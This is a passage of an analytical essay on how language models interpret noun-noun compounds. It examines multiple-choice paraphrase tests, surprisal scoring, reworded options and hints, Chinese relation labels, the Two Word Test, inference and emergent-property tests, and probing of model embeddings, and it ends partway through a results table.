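In a multiple-choice test, the examiner writes one paraphrase for each possible relation, and the model picks the right one. Rambelli, Chersoni and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind for English in *Can Large Language Models Interpret Noun-Noun Compounds?* In a talk about the same work, *What Mechanisms Underlie Linguistic Generalization In Large Language Models?*, Rambelli (2024) says the format is meant to keep models from parroting definitions.

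Of the roughly 19,000 compounds in Tratz's data, the team kept the 2,268 that also had concreteness ratings, which measure how far an expression refers to something people can perceive. They converted Tratz's labels to a coarser set of relations and dropped compounds that seemed ambiguous or produced odd paraphrases. This left 668 established compounds covering nine relations. A spreadsheet tool by the linguist Steve Pepper supplied a fixed pattern for each relation.

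| Example | Paraphrase | Compounds with this relation |
|---|---|---|
| *research group* | a group intended for research | 270 |
| *supermarket shelf* | a shelf that is located in a supermarket | 107 |
| *plastic bag* | a bag that is composed of plastic | 85 |
| *art class* | a class that is about art | 66 |
| *trash bag* | a bag that contains trash | 54 |
| *food company* | a company that produces food | 47 |
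| *car door* | a door that is part of a car | 16 |
| *bank loan* | a loan that a bank produces | 13 |
| *wind turbine* | a turbine that uses wind | 10 |

Each compound comes with all nine patterns, filled in with its two nouns, and only one counts as correct. For *olive oil*, it is "an oil that is composed of olives". Some of the wrong options are absurd, such as "an oil that is located in olives", but "an oil that olives produce" is hardly worse than the one marked correct. Most people would probably say "made from olives", which is not on the list. Random guessing would get 11% of the compounds right, and always choosing "intended for" would get 40%.

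### The least surprising sentence

Rambelli and colleagues used two methods to find out which option a model preferred. One relies on surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word after reading the words before it. They put each paraphrase into a full sentence and averaged the surprisal of its words:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + ... + sₙ) / n

Here sᵢ is the surprisal of token i (a word or word fragment), and n is the number of tokens. The option with the lowest average surprisal counts as the model's choice. In an example from Rambelli's talk, "olive oil is an oil composed of olives" should have a lower average than "olive oil is an oil intended for olives". Both sentences begin the same way, so the result depends on the probabilities the model assigns to "composed of" or "intended for", and then to "olives" after each phrase.

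This method works even with models that cannot follow instructions, and there is no written answer to misread. But a sentence can be probable for reasons unrelated to the compound. For example, a model may assign high probability to "composed of" after almost any noun. Averaging can also favour longer options. Suppose the opening words "research group is a group" have a total surprisal of 20, and the two endings have the values below.

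| Ending | Surprisal of the ending | Words in the sentence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| intended for research | 9 | 8 | 3.6 |
| that is composed of research | 12 | 10 | 3.2 |

With natural logarithms, the first sentence is about 20 times as probable as the second. The second still scores better, because predictable words such as *that* and *is* bring its average down. The real options had the same difference in length, and Rambelli and colleagues do not report results without the averaging.

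The table covers three models with 7 billion parameters, each tested in a base and an instruction-trained version. It gives the percentage of the 668 compounds for which each model chose the official answer. The last two columns show results for the other method, a written question.

| Model | Surprisal, base | Surprisal, instruction-trained | Question, one solved example | Question, three solved examples |
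|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 40.1 | 44.8 | 41 | 18 |
| Mistral | 40.3 | 42.8 | 59 | 56 |
| Falcon | 43.3 | 38.0 | 15 | 14 |

On surprisal, all six versions beat the older GPT-2 XL (33.8%) and BERT (26.2%), but none scored much above the 40% that always choosing "intended for" would give. They got nearly all the compounds like *plastic bag* and *food company* right and did badly on those like *research group*, the largest category, so they were not choosing "intended for" every time. The extra words in "that is composed of" may have helped with *plastic bag*, but they can't explain the good results for "produces", a short option.

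Ambiguity does not explain most of these errors either. If the errors arose because two paraphrases were both good, the official answer should usually have ranked second when it did not rank first. Rambelli and colleagues also score each compound as 1 divided by the official answer's rank, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 0.5, and report the average. Their figures imply that the instruction-trained Llama-2 averaged 0.27 on the compounds it got wrong, compared with 0.23 if the official answer were placed at random in one of the other eight ranks.

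The models did better on concrete compounds. If the analysis used the raw ratings, each extra point on the five-point concreteness scale roughly doubled the odds of a correct choice. Rambelli and colleagues compare this to the finding that people process concrete concepts faster than abstract ones. But concreteness also varies with the relation between the nouns. Compounds like *art class* have an average rating of 3.30, against 4.47 for those like *plastic bag*, and the correct paraphrase for the *art class* group uses the vague phrase "is about". The models may therefore have had trouble with abstract concepts, or only with the wording of that paraphrase.

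### Mistral's 59%

In the other method, the researchers asked the instruction-trained models which of nine numbered descriptions was most likely for a compound. They put one or three solved examples before the question because the models answered inconsistently without any.

Mistral chose the official answer for 59% of the compounds. Falcon did little better than guessing, but its surprisal scores were close to the other models', so it must have been able to distinguish more than its written answers showed. Llama-2's score fell from 41% to 18% when it got two more examples. The extra examples can't have removed any knowledge of compounds, so for these two models the question probably tested the ability to handle a multiple-choice format as much as it tested that knowledge.

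Mistral's accuracy varied greatly by relation. It chose correctly for 96% of compounds like *food company* but only 15% of those like *bank loan*. The options for these two relations contain almost the same words in a different order, so Mistral may have favoured "a company that produces food" whatever the compound. Ye and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 and got the same overall score for Mistral, but its F1 score for the *food company* relation, which is also lowered by choosing that relation wrongly, was only 62.5%. If Mistral again chose correctly for about 96% of these compounds, it was wrong more than half the times it chose that relation.

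The same models did better when people had worded the options. Rambelli and colleagues made a second test from Nakov's 250 compounds, in which the right answer was the verb people had suggested most often for each compound. Mistral got 80% with one solved example. Part of the improvement may come from the natural wording, but the wrong options also look easier to reject. For *pumpkin pie*, the wrong options included "a pie that is caused by a pumpkin" and "a pie that gives a pumpkin".

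Rambelli and colleagues read their results as support for Coil and Shwartz's view that models largely parrot definitions, but a multiple-choice test is weak evidence for that. A model that remembered a definition of *olive oil* could easily have picked the closest of the nine options. So if anything, errors on established compounds suggest that the models were not using remembered definitions well.

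### Apple parcels and glove containers

To test generalization, the team made novel compounds by replacing one noun with a broader term from WordNet. Replacing the modifier turned *apple orchard* into *pome orchard* (a pome is a fruit such as an apple or a pear), and replacing the head turned it into *apple parcel*. The team kept meaningful combinations that occurred fewer than 30 times in a large web corpus, and these covered four of the nine relations. Rambelli and colleagues report 64 novel compounds, but Ye and colleagues count 124 in the same dataset. The original surprisal scores are consistent with two sets of 60 and 64 compounds, so 64 is probably the size of one set.

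When surprisal determined the choice, no model chose the official answer for more than 28% of the novel compounds, and several were close to the 11% expected from guessing. Mistral did much better when asked a question with one solved example, scoring 57.8% on compounds with a new modifier, almost the same as on the established compounds, and 46.9% on those with a new head. With three examples, it scored 53.1% and 30%. The comparison with established compounds is rough because the novel ones cover fewer relations. But new heads were harder than new modifiers, as they had been for the classifiers of the 2010s.

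The test's validity depends largely on whether the official answers are right. Each novel compound keeps the answer of the compound it came from, on the assumption that replacing a word with a broader one doesn't change the relation. This works for *equipment box*, which came from *glove box* and is a box that contains equipment, but not for *apple parcel*. The official answer is "a parcel that produces apples", which makes sense only if the parcel is a piece of land. Most people would picture a package with apples in it.

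*Glove container* also came from *glove box*, so its official answer was "a container that contains gloves". With three solved examples, Mistral chose "a container intended for gloves", which Rambelli and colleagues counted as an error. They describe "intended for" as a fallback that the models chose because it is so general. That may be true of some answers, but this one is arguably better than the official answer, since an empty glove container is still a glove container.

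This category can change the result a great deal. When the head was new, Mistral with three examples chose the official answer for only 5% of the containment compounds, which appears to be one out of 19. If its other 18 answers were all as defensible as the one about gloves, its score for new heads would be 58% instead of 30%. Some of them probably weren't, so 58% is an upper limit for this correction.

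People who took similar tests had the same problem. Rambelli's talk gives preliminary results for 126 compounds, and native English speakers did better than Italian students on the novel ones. The students tended to choose "intended for", much as the models did. For *conveyance trip*, derived from *boat trip*, they chose "a trip intended for conveyance" rather than a trip that uses a conveyance, which seems a reasonable choice.

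In the later version by Rambelli and Bolognesi, native speakers preferred to describe *peanut butter* as "butter that contains peanuts", and the students preferred "butter composed of peanuts". The two groups were presumably thinking of the same food. If only one of these options counted as correct, one group would be wrong because of its choice of verb. Rambelli and Bolognesi avoided this by measuring how much people's choices varied, which doesn't require a right answer.

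The problem was foreseeable, because Tratz and Hovy had deliberately avoided a general-purpose category. The conversion to nine relations brought one back and made it the official answer for two fifths of the compounds. Rambelli and colleagues acknowledge that assuming one correct relation per compound is a simplification, and that they could not tell how well Tratz's annotators had agreed on each compound.

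### Clearer options, and clumsier ones

Ye and colleagues attributed the low scores to the questions rather than the models' capacity. They first tried to make the options clearer by having OpenAI's o3 model rewrite each one for each compound, using Tratz's full definition of the relation, which usually lists several verbs. For example, "a class that is about art" became "a class that teaches art".

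With no solved examples, GPT-4o rose from 69.6% to 74.4%, or about 32 more compounds out of 668. Mistral rose from 59.1% to 70.8%, and reached 72.8% with one example. Among the relations, Mistral gained most on the two vaguest options. Its F1 score rose from 54.6% to 72.3% for "intended for" and from 62.7% to 74.3% for "is about", while "produces" barely changed. Compounds like *art class* were no more concrete than before, so vague wording must account for some of the difficulty that looked like an effect of concreteness.

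GPT-4o also improved on the novel compounds, from 59.6% to 63.1% with new modifiers and from 51.4% to 55.7% with new heads. These scores still depend on answers such as "a parcel that produces apples".

However, the wrong options came out worse than the right ones. o3 rewrote all nine using only the words of the definition and the two nouns, which produces nonsense when the definition doesn't fit the compound. The new options for *trash bag* included "An trash that bag creates" and "A bag that uses trash to perform where trash is the tool". The official answer became "A bag that physically holds trash", which is short and grammatical. The main competitor, "a bag intended for trash", became "A bag that is designed to perform the activity related to trash". A model could now pick the official answer because it was the best worded, even if it still interpreted *trash bag* as a bag for trash.

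Ye and colleagues had people check other parts of their data but do not report having them check the rewritten options. They could have measured the effect by asking a model to choose the best-written option without mentioning the compound. If the model often picked the official answer, part of the improvement would be unrelated to interpretation.

The rewriting also completed part of the task for the models being tested. To produce "a class that teaches art", o3 had to identify teaching as the connection between a class and art. The model taking the test then only had to accept that paraphrase. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can recognize a good paraphrase, but it is easier than the original task.

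The new options may not have helped Llama-2. Ye and colleagues report that its score with one solved example rose from 19.6% to 30.5%, but Rambelli and colleagues had reported 41% for the same model with the original options. If their figure is right, the new wording lowered Llama-2's score. The two teams' results agree closely for Mistral and for Llama-2 with three examples, so the discrepancy, which neither team explains, seems limited to this one condition.

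### Is an empty trash bag still a trash bag?

In the second half of their study, Ye and colleagues examine compounds with more than one reading. They had o3 describe each noun's category, parts, origin and purpose, and then look for ways one noun could fill a gap in the other's description. For *court approval*, the court can grant the approval or, less naturally, be a building that needs it. Two graduate students then removed unreasonable readings and added missing ones. They agreed with each other about 90% of the time and revised the readings of about a tenth of the compounds.

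On this count, 365 of the 668 compounds (55%) had two readings, even though Rambelli and colleagues had tried to exclude ambiguous compounds. This is not surprising, since people rarely all chose the same relation in the 2018 study mentioned by Shen and Baayen. Shwartz and Dagan had also raised this problem for Tratz's labels, using *business zone* as an example.

A perfect interpreter who accepted both readings and chose between them at random would score only 73% on the original answer key. GPT-4o's 70% is close to that score. But people usually prefer one reading, and the key presumably matches their preference more often than not. If the key had the preferred reading for every compound, and the interpreter chose that reading four times out of five, the expected score would be 89%.

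Many of these double readings describe the same object in two ways, whereas *plastic saw* is really ambiguous. A trash bag that contains trash is also intended for trash, and it remains a trash bag before, during and after use. "Intended for" is one of the readings for 283 of the 365 compounds. It is most often paired with "produces". A food company, for example, produces food because that is its purpose.

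Accepting either reading would make the test too easy. A program that always chose "intended for" would get 419 of the 668 compounds right, or 63%, which is higher than Mistral's score on the original key.

Ye and colleagues instead added information to indicate which reading they wanted. They first added a short hint, such as IN_CURRENT_USE = yes for the *trash bag* that contains trash. They then added a sentence that used the compound in a suitable situation, such as somebody tying up a trash bag and leaving it at the curb. The table gives scores on the original answer key, with no solved examples.

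| Model | Original options | Reworded options | Original options and hint | Original options, hint and sentence | Reworded options, hint and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 12.7 | 24.7 | 39.1 | 42.1 | 44.9 |
| Mistral | 59.1 | 70.8 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o | 69.6 | 74.4 | 80.2 | 80.7 | 80.8 |

Hints helped all three models more than rewording did, and GPT-4o gained about 11 points from them. Adding the sentence and the new wording to the hint helped little, except with Llama-2.

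The 11-point difference in GPT-4o's score may not be due to ambiguity alone, because o3 knew the right relation when it wrote each hint, and some hints come close to stating it. For *trash bag*, one example Ye and colleagues give is TRASH_IN_BAG = yes, which leaves little doubt that the answer is "a bag that contains trash". Two PhD students looked for phrases that gave the answer away and had about a quarter of the hints rewritten, but deciding which phrases did so was a matter of judgment.

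The unambiguous compounds are also evidence that the hints did more than settle ambiguities. They make up 45.4% of the dataset and 45.2% of the answers that the hints corrected. Ambiguous compounds are therefore a slight majority of both, so their majority among the corrections is little evidence for Ye and colleagues' view that hints are especially valuable when readings compete. A compound with only one reading has nothing to disambiguate, so its hint must have helped in some other way, perhaps by suggesting a concrete situation or by revealing the answer.

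The models did use the context, though. In a stricter test, Ye and colleagues gave credit for an ambiguous compound only if the model chose correctly in both of its contexts. With the hint, the sentence and the new wording, GPT-4o got 69.9% of all compounds right. Even if it made no mistakes on the 303 unambiguous compounds, it must have got both readings right for at least 164 of the 365 ambiguous ones. A model that gave the same answer in both contexts would have got none of the ambiguous compounds right, because their two readings have different answers.

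### Twelve labels and three annotators

Qiu and colleagues gave their models an inference task and a relation test, and the relation test shows how unclear labels can affect scores in another language. Three graduate students labeled 2,083 Chinese noun compounds from the *People's Daily* with eleven relations, such as FOR, ABOUT and IN, or with OTHER. They could give a compound several labels and used 2.1 on average.

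To measure agreement, Qiu and colleagues divided the number of labels that two students shared by the total number of different labels they had used. If one student labels *Chinese painting* as FROM and ABOUT, and another only as FROM, the overlap is one out of two, or 0.5. The average was 0.412. All three students agreed on 458 compounds, and two of them agreed on another 1,056. The researchers discarded the 569 compounds on which no two students agreed and used the majority's choice as the answer for the remaining 1,514.

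The models had to rank the relations from most to least likely. The last two rows of the table are not models. The fixed list gives the five most common answers (FOR, ABOUT, IN, HAVE and MAKE) in the same order for every compound, and its scores come from the published counts.

| | Right answer first | Right answer in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-plus | 36.1% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 23.4% | 60.7% |
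| GPT-4o-mini | 8.2% | 69.2% |
| *Random order* | 8.3% | 41.7% |
| *Fixed list* | 28.4% | about 80% |

Only Qwen-plus beat the fixed list on first choices, and no model beat it on the top five. Four smaller models put the right answer first for between 2% and 13% of the compounds, but their scores may be unreliable. One of them, Qwen-7B, scored lower for the top five (2.0%) than for first place (6.7%), which would be impossible if both scores covered the same answers.

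GPT-4o-mini included the right relation in its top five 69% of the time but ranked it first only 8% of the time. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it could pick out plausible relations but had trouble identifying the right one among them. That difficulty alone would not explain the 8%, since putting the same five candidates in random order would have placed the right one first about 14% of the time. A habit of starting with the same relation could explain the lower score, but the published results do not show which relations it put first. The 69% is also weak evidence that it knew the plausible relations, since a list made without regard to the compound does better.

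Qwen-plus's score of 36% looks less poor in comparison with people. By the published counts, if one of the three students had been graded against another's labels, the score would have been about 54% on the 1,514 compounds, even after the researchers had removed the most disputed ones. Qwen-plus had to match a majority, which is probably a little easier than matching one person. It still seems to have done worse than a trained annotator, but by about 20 points, whereas it fell 64 points short of a perfect score.

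### Where the missing points went

Models that take the same test are scored against the same answer key, so the key can't explain differences between them. With the original options and no solved examples, Llama-2 scored 13%, Mistral 59% and GPT-4o 70%. Flaws in the key therefore can't account for most of Llama-2's errors, though many may reflect trouble with the format rather than with compounds. They can't account for the 28-point gap between Qwen-plus and GPT-4o-mini in Chinese either.

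The division is less clear for GPT-4o, which missed about 30% of the official answers. Rewording the options recovered 5 points, and the hints recovered 11. The two gains overlap, so together they came to only about 11 points, or a little over a third of the errors. These experiments can attribute at most those 11 points to vague wording and competing readings, and probably fewer, because some of the new options and hints pointed to the answer.

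The other 19 points are a mix of GPT-4o's mistakes and official answers that people would dispute even with the hint. Nobody has published human scores on these 668 questions, so there is no way to separate the two. It would help to ask people to rate every option, as *Conceptual Combination in Large Language Models* did with the plausibility of paraphrases. A model would then lose little for choosing "a container intended for gloves" and much more for choosing "a container that gloves produce".

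## Tests that go beyond paraphrase

A machine that explains *chocolate crocodile* correctly appears to have put two ideas together. The reasoning behind that impression has four steps:

1. The system gives an acceptable paraphrase of a compound.
2. An acceptable paraphrase states the relation between the two nouns.
3. The compound does not express that relation, so the system must have worked it out from what it knows about both nouns.
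4. The system therefore builds the meaning of the compound from its parts.

Step 2 fails if the paraphrase is generic. "Road for access" may satisfy a judge, but it leaves the reader to work out the relation. Step 3 fails if the system has memorized a definition, because someone else worked out the relation. It also fails if the system uses only one of the nouns, like a program that answers "source" for every compound ending in *oil*. The argument needs a test that rules out all three possibilities.

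Some researchers have tested models on unfamiliar compounds, but the results are hard to interpret. GPT-3's failures with the nonsense strings of Li and colleagues could have several causes, and the overlap that Coil and Shwartz found between its paraphrases and web text doesn't prove copying. Other researchers have changed the task, requiring a system to notice that two nouns are in the wrong order, draw a conclusion from a compound, or name a property that neither noun has alone. Some have also looked inside the model for a representation of the relation between the nouns.

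### Toy stores and toy boxes

Step 4 assumes that the parts of a compound can supply its meaning, but linguists disagree about this. Li and colleagues attribute to Barbara Partee the view that compounds are essentially memorized. Potts quotes a milder claim from her 1995 chapter, that there is "no general rule" for working out what a compound means. Toy stores usually sell toys and toy boxes usually hold them, but the words don't specify which relation applies. Partee argues that speakers generally can't interpret a new compound from knowledge of the language alone, although they can interpret a new combination of adjective and noun that way. They may still work out what the compound means, without having memorized it, by adding what they know about stores and boxes.

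The contrast with adjectives is also less sharp than it sounds. Potts lists examples from Partee's work, including *flat tire*, *flat note* and *flat beer*. The tire lacks air, the note is too low and the beer has lost its bubbles. If interpreting ordinary adjectives takes this much knowledge of the world, a test that required machines to derive compound meanings from language alone would set a standard that people don't meet either.

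On the opposing view, compound meanings follow patterns that memorization would not explain. Judith Levi's nine predicates are one proposal for what those patterns are. Edward Wisniewski and Bradley Love compared compounds for office supplies and wildlife and found systematic differences in the relations. Levin, Glass and Jurafsky's results on *stew skillet* and *swamp squash* also fit this view. They accept that interpretation depends on context, but think the challenge is to explain how.

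Both sides may be right. Levin's pattern predicts only the broad type of relation in *stew skillet*, so the exact relation still has to come from knowledge of stew and skillets.

Li and colleagues call compound meanings systematic in the sense that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made famous in a 1988 article on neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the ability to understand a sentence comes with the ability to understand others that have the same parts and structure. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They thought this counted against neural networks as models of the mind, because someone could train a network to handle one sentence and not the other. If a network handled both, that would be an accident of training.

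Agreement among people is weaker evidence of a systematic ability than Li and colleagues suggest. A program that paraphrased every compound with *for* would be perfectly predictable, but nobody would credit it with one. The closest match to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example is a compound and its reversal. A system that understands *dog house* should also understand *house dog* and give it a different meaning. Li and colleagues recommend a test of this kind, with pairs such as *duck potato* and *potato duck*, because GPT-3 had sometimes confused the head with the modifier.

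### The chocolate labrador

A system might explain *chocolate crocodile* by finding *chocolate bunny* and swapping the animal. Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably not call that a systematic ability, since it depends on which similar compounds the system has encountered. But analogy models predict the meanings of Chinese compounds about as well as models with one general operation, and people may well rely on analogy too. A definition of understanding that rules out analogy might therefore rule out the way people understand compounds.

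How the system chooses its model matters more. *Chocolate labrador* and *chocolate bunny* look equally close to *chocolate crocodile*, because all three combine chocolate with an animal. But a chocolate labrador is a live dog with a brown coat. To prefer the bunny, a system has to know that labradors come in a few named colors, that crocodiles don't, and that shops sell chocolate in the shape of animals. A system that regularly makes such choices well is using knowledge of both nouns, and it's hard to see what else understanding would require.

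A system that picks the nearest compound by shared words or rough similarity would succeed only when that compound was a suitable model. Versley's example of a failure was borrowing *serve* from *wine bar* to interpret *liquor store*. Careless analogy is therefore a fourth rival explanation. It should produce errors where the nearest compound is misleading, so a good test would include many items like the labrador, though the tests below mostly do not.

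### *Goat sky* and *ball beach*

In *The Two Word Test*, Riccardi and Desai (2023) had language models judge whether pairs of nouns are meaningful, as *baby boy* is and *goat sky* isn't. The models can't use grammar to reject *goat sky*, as they could with *ball red*, because any English noun can stand before any other.

The pairs and the human ratings came from *Noun–noun combination* by Graves, Binder and Seidenberg (2012). According to *Understanding Karma Police*, which used the same data, they combined 500 concrete nouns, kept 1,080 pairs that occurred in a collection of seven billion words of online discussion, and then reversed each one, so that *bike pants* also gave *pants bike*. 150 people rated pairs from 0 (makes no sense) to 4 (makes complete sense). Riccardi and Desai dropped the 392 pairs with average ratings between 1.5 and 2.5, which left 1,768. They count 977 as nonsense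 and 761 as meaningful, a total that is 30 too few, but the error hardly affects the results.

The test was run on the April 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. In the main version, the models rated each pair on the same 0–4 scale as the people. A rating counted as a failure if it had less than a 5% probability of coming from the distribution of human ratings for that pair. By this definition, a typical person would fail on roughly one pair in twenty.

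In a second version, the models only had to answer "makes sense" or "nonsense". Riccardi and Desai report two measures for it. If H is the share of meaningful pairs that a model accepts and F the share of nonsense pairs that it accepts, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

ln β = (z(F)² − z(H)²) / 2

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of pair better, and β measures whether it leans toward yes or no. Together, d′ and β determine H and F. For example, GPT-4's d′ of 1.79 and β of about 1.5 give z(H) = 0.68 and z(F) = −1.11. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

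| Model | Failed ratings, all pairs | Failed ratings, 868 clearest pairs | Meaningful pairs accepted | Nonsense pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 23.2% | 75% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.3% | 62.4% | 93% | 75% |
| Bard | 42.7% | 57.9% | 77% | 57% |

GPT-4 failed far more often than a person would. Some of the failures may reflect how the models used the rating scale, since all three gave mostly 2s and 3s while people's average ratings clustered near the ends. With only two answers to choose from, GPT-4 did much better than the other models. Riccardi and Desai report that it still differed significantly from people, but their statistical test compares only the total numbers of "makes sense" and "nonsense" answers, so a model could match those totals and be wrong about most of the pairs.

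The team published a later version in 2024 with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1 Pro, and all four did poorly at rating the pairs. In the University of South Carolina's *A penny for your bots* (2024), Desai says the models "try to make sense of everything". That explanation fits GPT-3.5 in the table, which accepted three quarters of the meaningless pairs, but not the yes-or-no answers of the 2023 GPT-4, which rejected meaningful pairs more often than it accepted meaningless ones.

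Trying to make sense of an odd pair is sometimes reasonable. A farmer who kept kangaroos for their meat might well say *meat kangaroo*, on the pattern of *dairy cow*, though the university's article gives it as an example of nonsense that a model would accept. In an essay that the Sun Journal republished from *The Conversation*, Desai grants that a beach covered with balls could be called a *ball beach*, and that the test has no objectively right answers. The test measures whether a model's judgments about which pairs are in use match people's. A paraphrase test with novel compounds instead rewards finding a meaning for an unfamiliar pair, so a model that interprets *chocolate crocodile* well could lose points on Desai's test for the same ability.

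The reversed pairs rule out shortcuts that ignore word order. *Beach ball* and *ball beach* contain the same nouns, so a program that checks only whether the nouns go together can't tell them apart. A program that considers only one noun and its position could still do fairly well, because *beach* and *baby* often come first. A program that fitted a generic phrase to any two nouns would accept nearly everything, much as GPT-3.5 did.

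A program could score well without knowing what any of the pairs mean. The meaningful pairs mostly come from real text and the nonsense pairs mostly don't, so the program could just check whether it has seen each pair before.

Graves and colleagues also removed pairs that make sense in both orders. That was reasonable for their purposes, but it excluded the pairs closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, so a model can pass the Two Word Test without showing that it gives *dog house* and *house dog* different meanings.

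### Is there chocolate in the cake?

In an inference test, a system reads one sentence and judges whether a second sentence follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Qiu and colleagues used a Chinese dataset of 3,740 such pairs, which He Zhou and colleagues had built in 2024 from 625 noun compounds and 66 sentence templates. In one pair, an athlete has a stainless steel lunch box, and it follows that the box is made of stainless steel. In another, a janitor ate chocolate cake, and the second sentence contradicts this by stating that there was no chocolate in the cake.

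The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last row is the score for always answering that the second sentence follows.

| System | No solved examples | Three solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.3 | 80.4 |
| Qwen-plus | 76.7 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.9 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72.9 | – |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 57.7 | – |
| *Always "follows"* | 41.8 | – |

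RoBERTa and BERT are older models that needed fine-tuning, or further training, to do the task. They were fine-tuned on 50,000 general inference problems with no special focus on compounds, so RoBERTa's 73% shows how well general inference skill works here. GPT-4o-mini scored higher only when given three solved examples. Those examples can't have taught it much about compounds. They more likely showed it how the dataset distinguishes the three answers, in which case its 68% without examples understates its knowledge of compounds.

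GPT-4o-mini had ranked the right relation first for only 8% of compounds when it had to choose among twelve labels. The two tests used different compounds, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the difficulty came from the labels rather than from understanding the compounds. A person can be sure that a stainless steel lunch box is made of steel without knowing whether a linguist would label the relation MAKE, HAVE or FROM.

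Inference questions make generic answers less useful. A system that interprets *chocolate cake* only as a cake that has something to do with chocolate has no basis for deciding whether someone who ate the cake ate any chocolate. But the compounds tested are common, so a system could answer many of the questions from memorized definitions.

A system could reach other correct answers by guessing from the modifier. Zhou and colleagues took their compounds from a collection whose labels describe the modifier rather than the relation, so the *birthday* in *birthday dress* counts as a time. If the templates follow those labels, a system needs to know only that stainless steel is a material, and it would answer correctly whether the athlete had a lunch box or a spoon. Wording may also help, because the word *no* in the second sentence about the cake hints at a contradiction even without the first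 sentence. Qiu and colleagues don't report a score for models that saw only the second sentence, which would show how much such hints raise scores.

A harder version would use compounds whose modifiers don't have their usual meaning. "The janitor walked a chocolate labrador" does not imply that the dog contained chocolate, but a system would wrongly infer this if it relied on the word *chocolate* alone or on an analogy with *chocolate cake*.

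### Peeled apples

Some of what people know about a combined concept isn't true of either part. Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) sort the properties of a combination into three types in *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*. A component property comes from one of the parts, such as the redness of an apple on a toothpick. An emergent property is new, such as the instability of the apple on the toothpick. A canceled property is lost in the combination, such as the crispness of an apple that has gone rotten. A peeled apple has both a canceled property, redness, and an emergent one, whiteness.

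The same scheme suits noun compounds. A chocolate crocodile melts in the sun because chocolate does. It isn't dangerous, though crocodiles are. It may well be hollow, as chocolate animals often are, though neither chocolate nor crocodiles normally are. Someone who knows all this has an idea of the object that goes beyond the paraphrase "crocodile made of chocolate".

Most of the phrases in Song's dataset are not noun compounds. The researchers searched a large text collection for comparisons, such as "as unstable as an apple on a toothpick", and left out phrases listed in ConceptNet, a database of common concepts, because models might have memorized them. GPT-4o-mini proposed properties and human annotators labeled their types, producing 12,315 items: 8,201 component properties, 2,501 emergent and 1,613 canceled.

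To check that the phrases were unusual, Song and colleagues calculated how often the two words of each phrase occur together compared with chance:

PMI = log₂ [ P(both words together) / (P(first word) × P(second word)) ]

The average was −1.03, so the words occurred together about half as often as chance would predict. For two-word entries in ConceptNet it was 5.78, or about 55 times as often as chance. The calculation leaves out phrases that never occurred in the reference collection, so the dataset as a whole is even more unusual than the figure suggests.

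Models had three tasks: to give an emergent or canceled property for a phrase, to complete a phrase so that it had a certain property, and to name the type of a property. For the second task, the instruction might be to make an apple rare in an emergent way. "A blue apple" is a good answer because neither apples nor blue things are rare, while "an overripe apple" is a bad one. Another language model scored the free-form answers, and its scores closely matched human judgments.

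Song and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. All six had trouble creating phrases with emergent properties and tended to produce phrases in which one word already had the property. This resembles guessing from one noun, because a single word supplies the property and the combination adds nothing.

This doesn't show that the models couldn't understand such phrases, because inventing a phrase with an emergent property is a creative task. Many people who see at once why a blue apple is rare would struggle to come up with the example. The models also improved on all the generative tasks when Song and colleagues had them search for related concepts first. In this search, a model starts from the two words, collects associated concepts, discards the irrelevant ones and repeats the process up to five times before it answers.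 The associations could come from ConceptNet or from the model itself. When they came from the model, it must already have had some of the knowledge it needed but failed to use it without the search.

Tests of emergent properties are the hardest of these to pass by a shortcut. If neither part has the property, a system can't get it from one word alone, and unusual phrases seldom have a definition it could have memorized. A careless analogy could still work, as when a system says a chocolate crocodile is hollow because chocolate bunnies are. But the system would have to choose chocolate bunnies as the analogy over chocolate labradors, which are only chocolate in colour.

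### Looking for the relation inside a model

Different ways of producing an answer can end in the same words, so some researchers have examined the numbers inside a model as it reads a compound. Ormerod, Martínez del Rincón and Devereux (2024), in *How Is a “Kitchen Chair” like a “Farm Horse”?*, used 300 compounds that Christina Gagné had arranged in 60 groups of five. This is one of the groups:

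| Compound | Compared with *gas lamp* |
|---|---|
| *gas lamp* | – |
| *battery lamp* | same head, same relation |
| *cabin lamp* | same head, different relation |
| *gas car* | same modifier, same relation |
| *gas hose* | same modifier, different relation |

*Battery lamp* and *cabin lamp* each share one word with *gas lamp*, but only *battery lamp* has the same relation between its words, because a battery lamp uses a battery and a gas lamp uses gas. If a model represents *gas lamp* as more similar to *battery lamp* than to *cabin lamp*, the shared word can't be the reason.

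The researchers put each compound into a plain sentence, such as "It is a gas lamp", and took the model's embedding of the compound at every layer, or successive stage of processing. They calculated how similar the embeddings were for many pairs of compounds, then correlated these similarities with whether each pair shared a relation. As a control, they gave the model the two nouns in separate sentences, such as "It is a war" and "They are riots" for *war riots*, and averaged the results. If the model only added up separate information about each noun, processing them together should make no difference.

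Ormerod and colleagues tested six types of model from BERT's generation. In the four trained on English alone, the embeddings matched human judgments of the relations better when the models processed the nouns together. The researchers conclude that the best of these models combine information about the two nouns, rather than relying only on the separate words or on how often each occurs with a relation.

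Kendrick and colleagues repeated the experiment with small models that predict the next word. These models read from left to right, so their state at the modifier can't contain anything about the head. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer, first at the modifier and then at the word after the compound.

| Model | At the modifier | After the whole compound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
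| Phi-1 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 1.5 billion parameters | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.09 | 0.21 |

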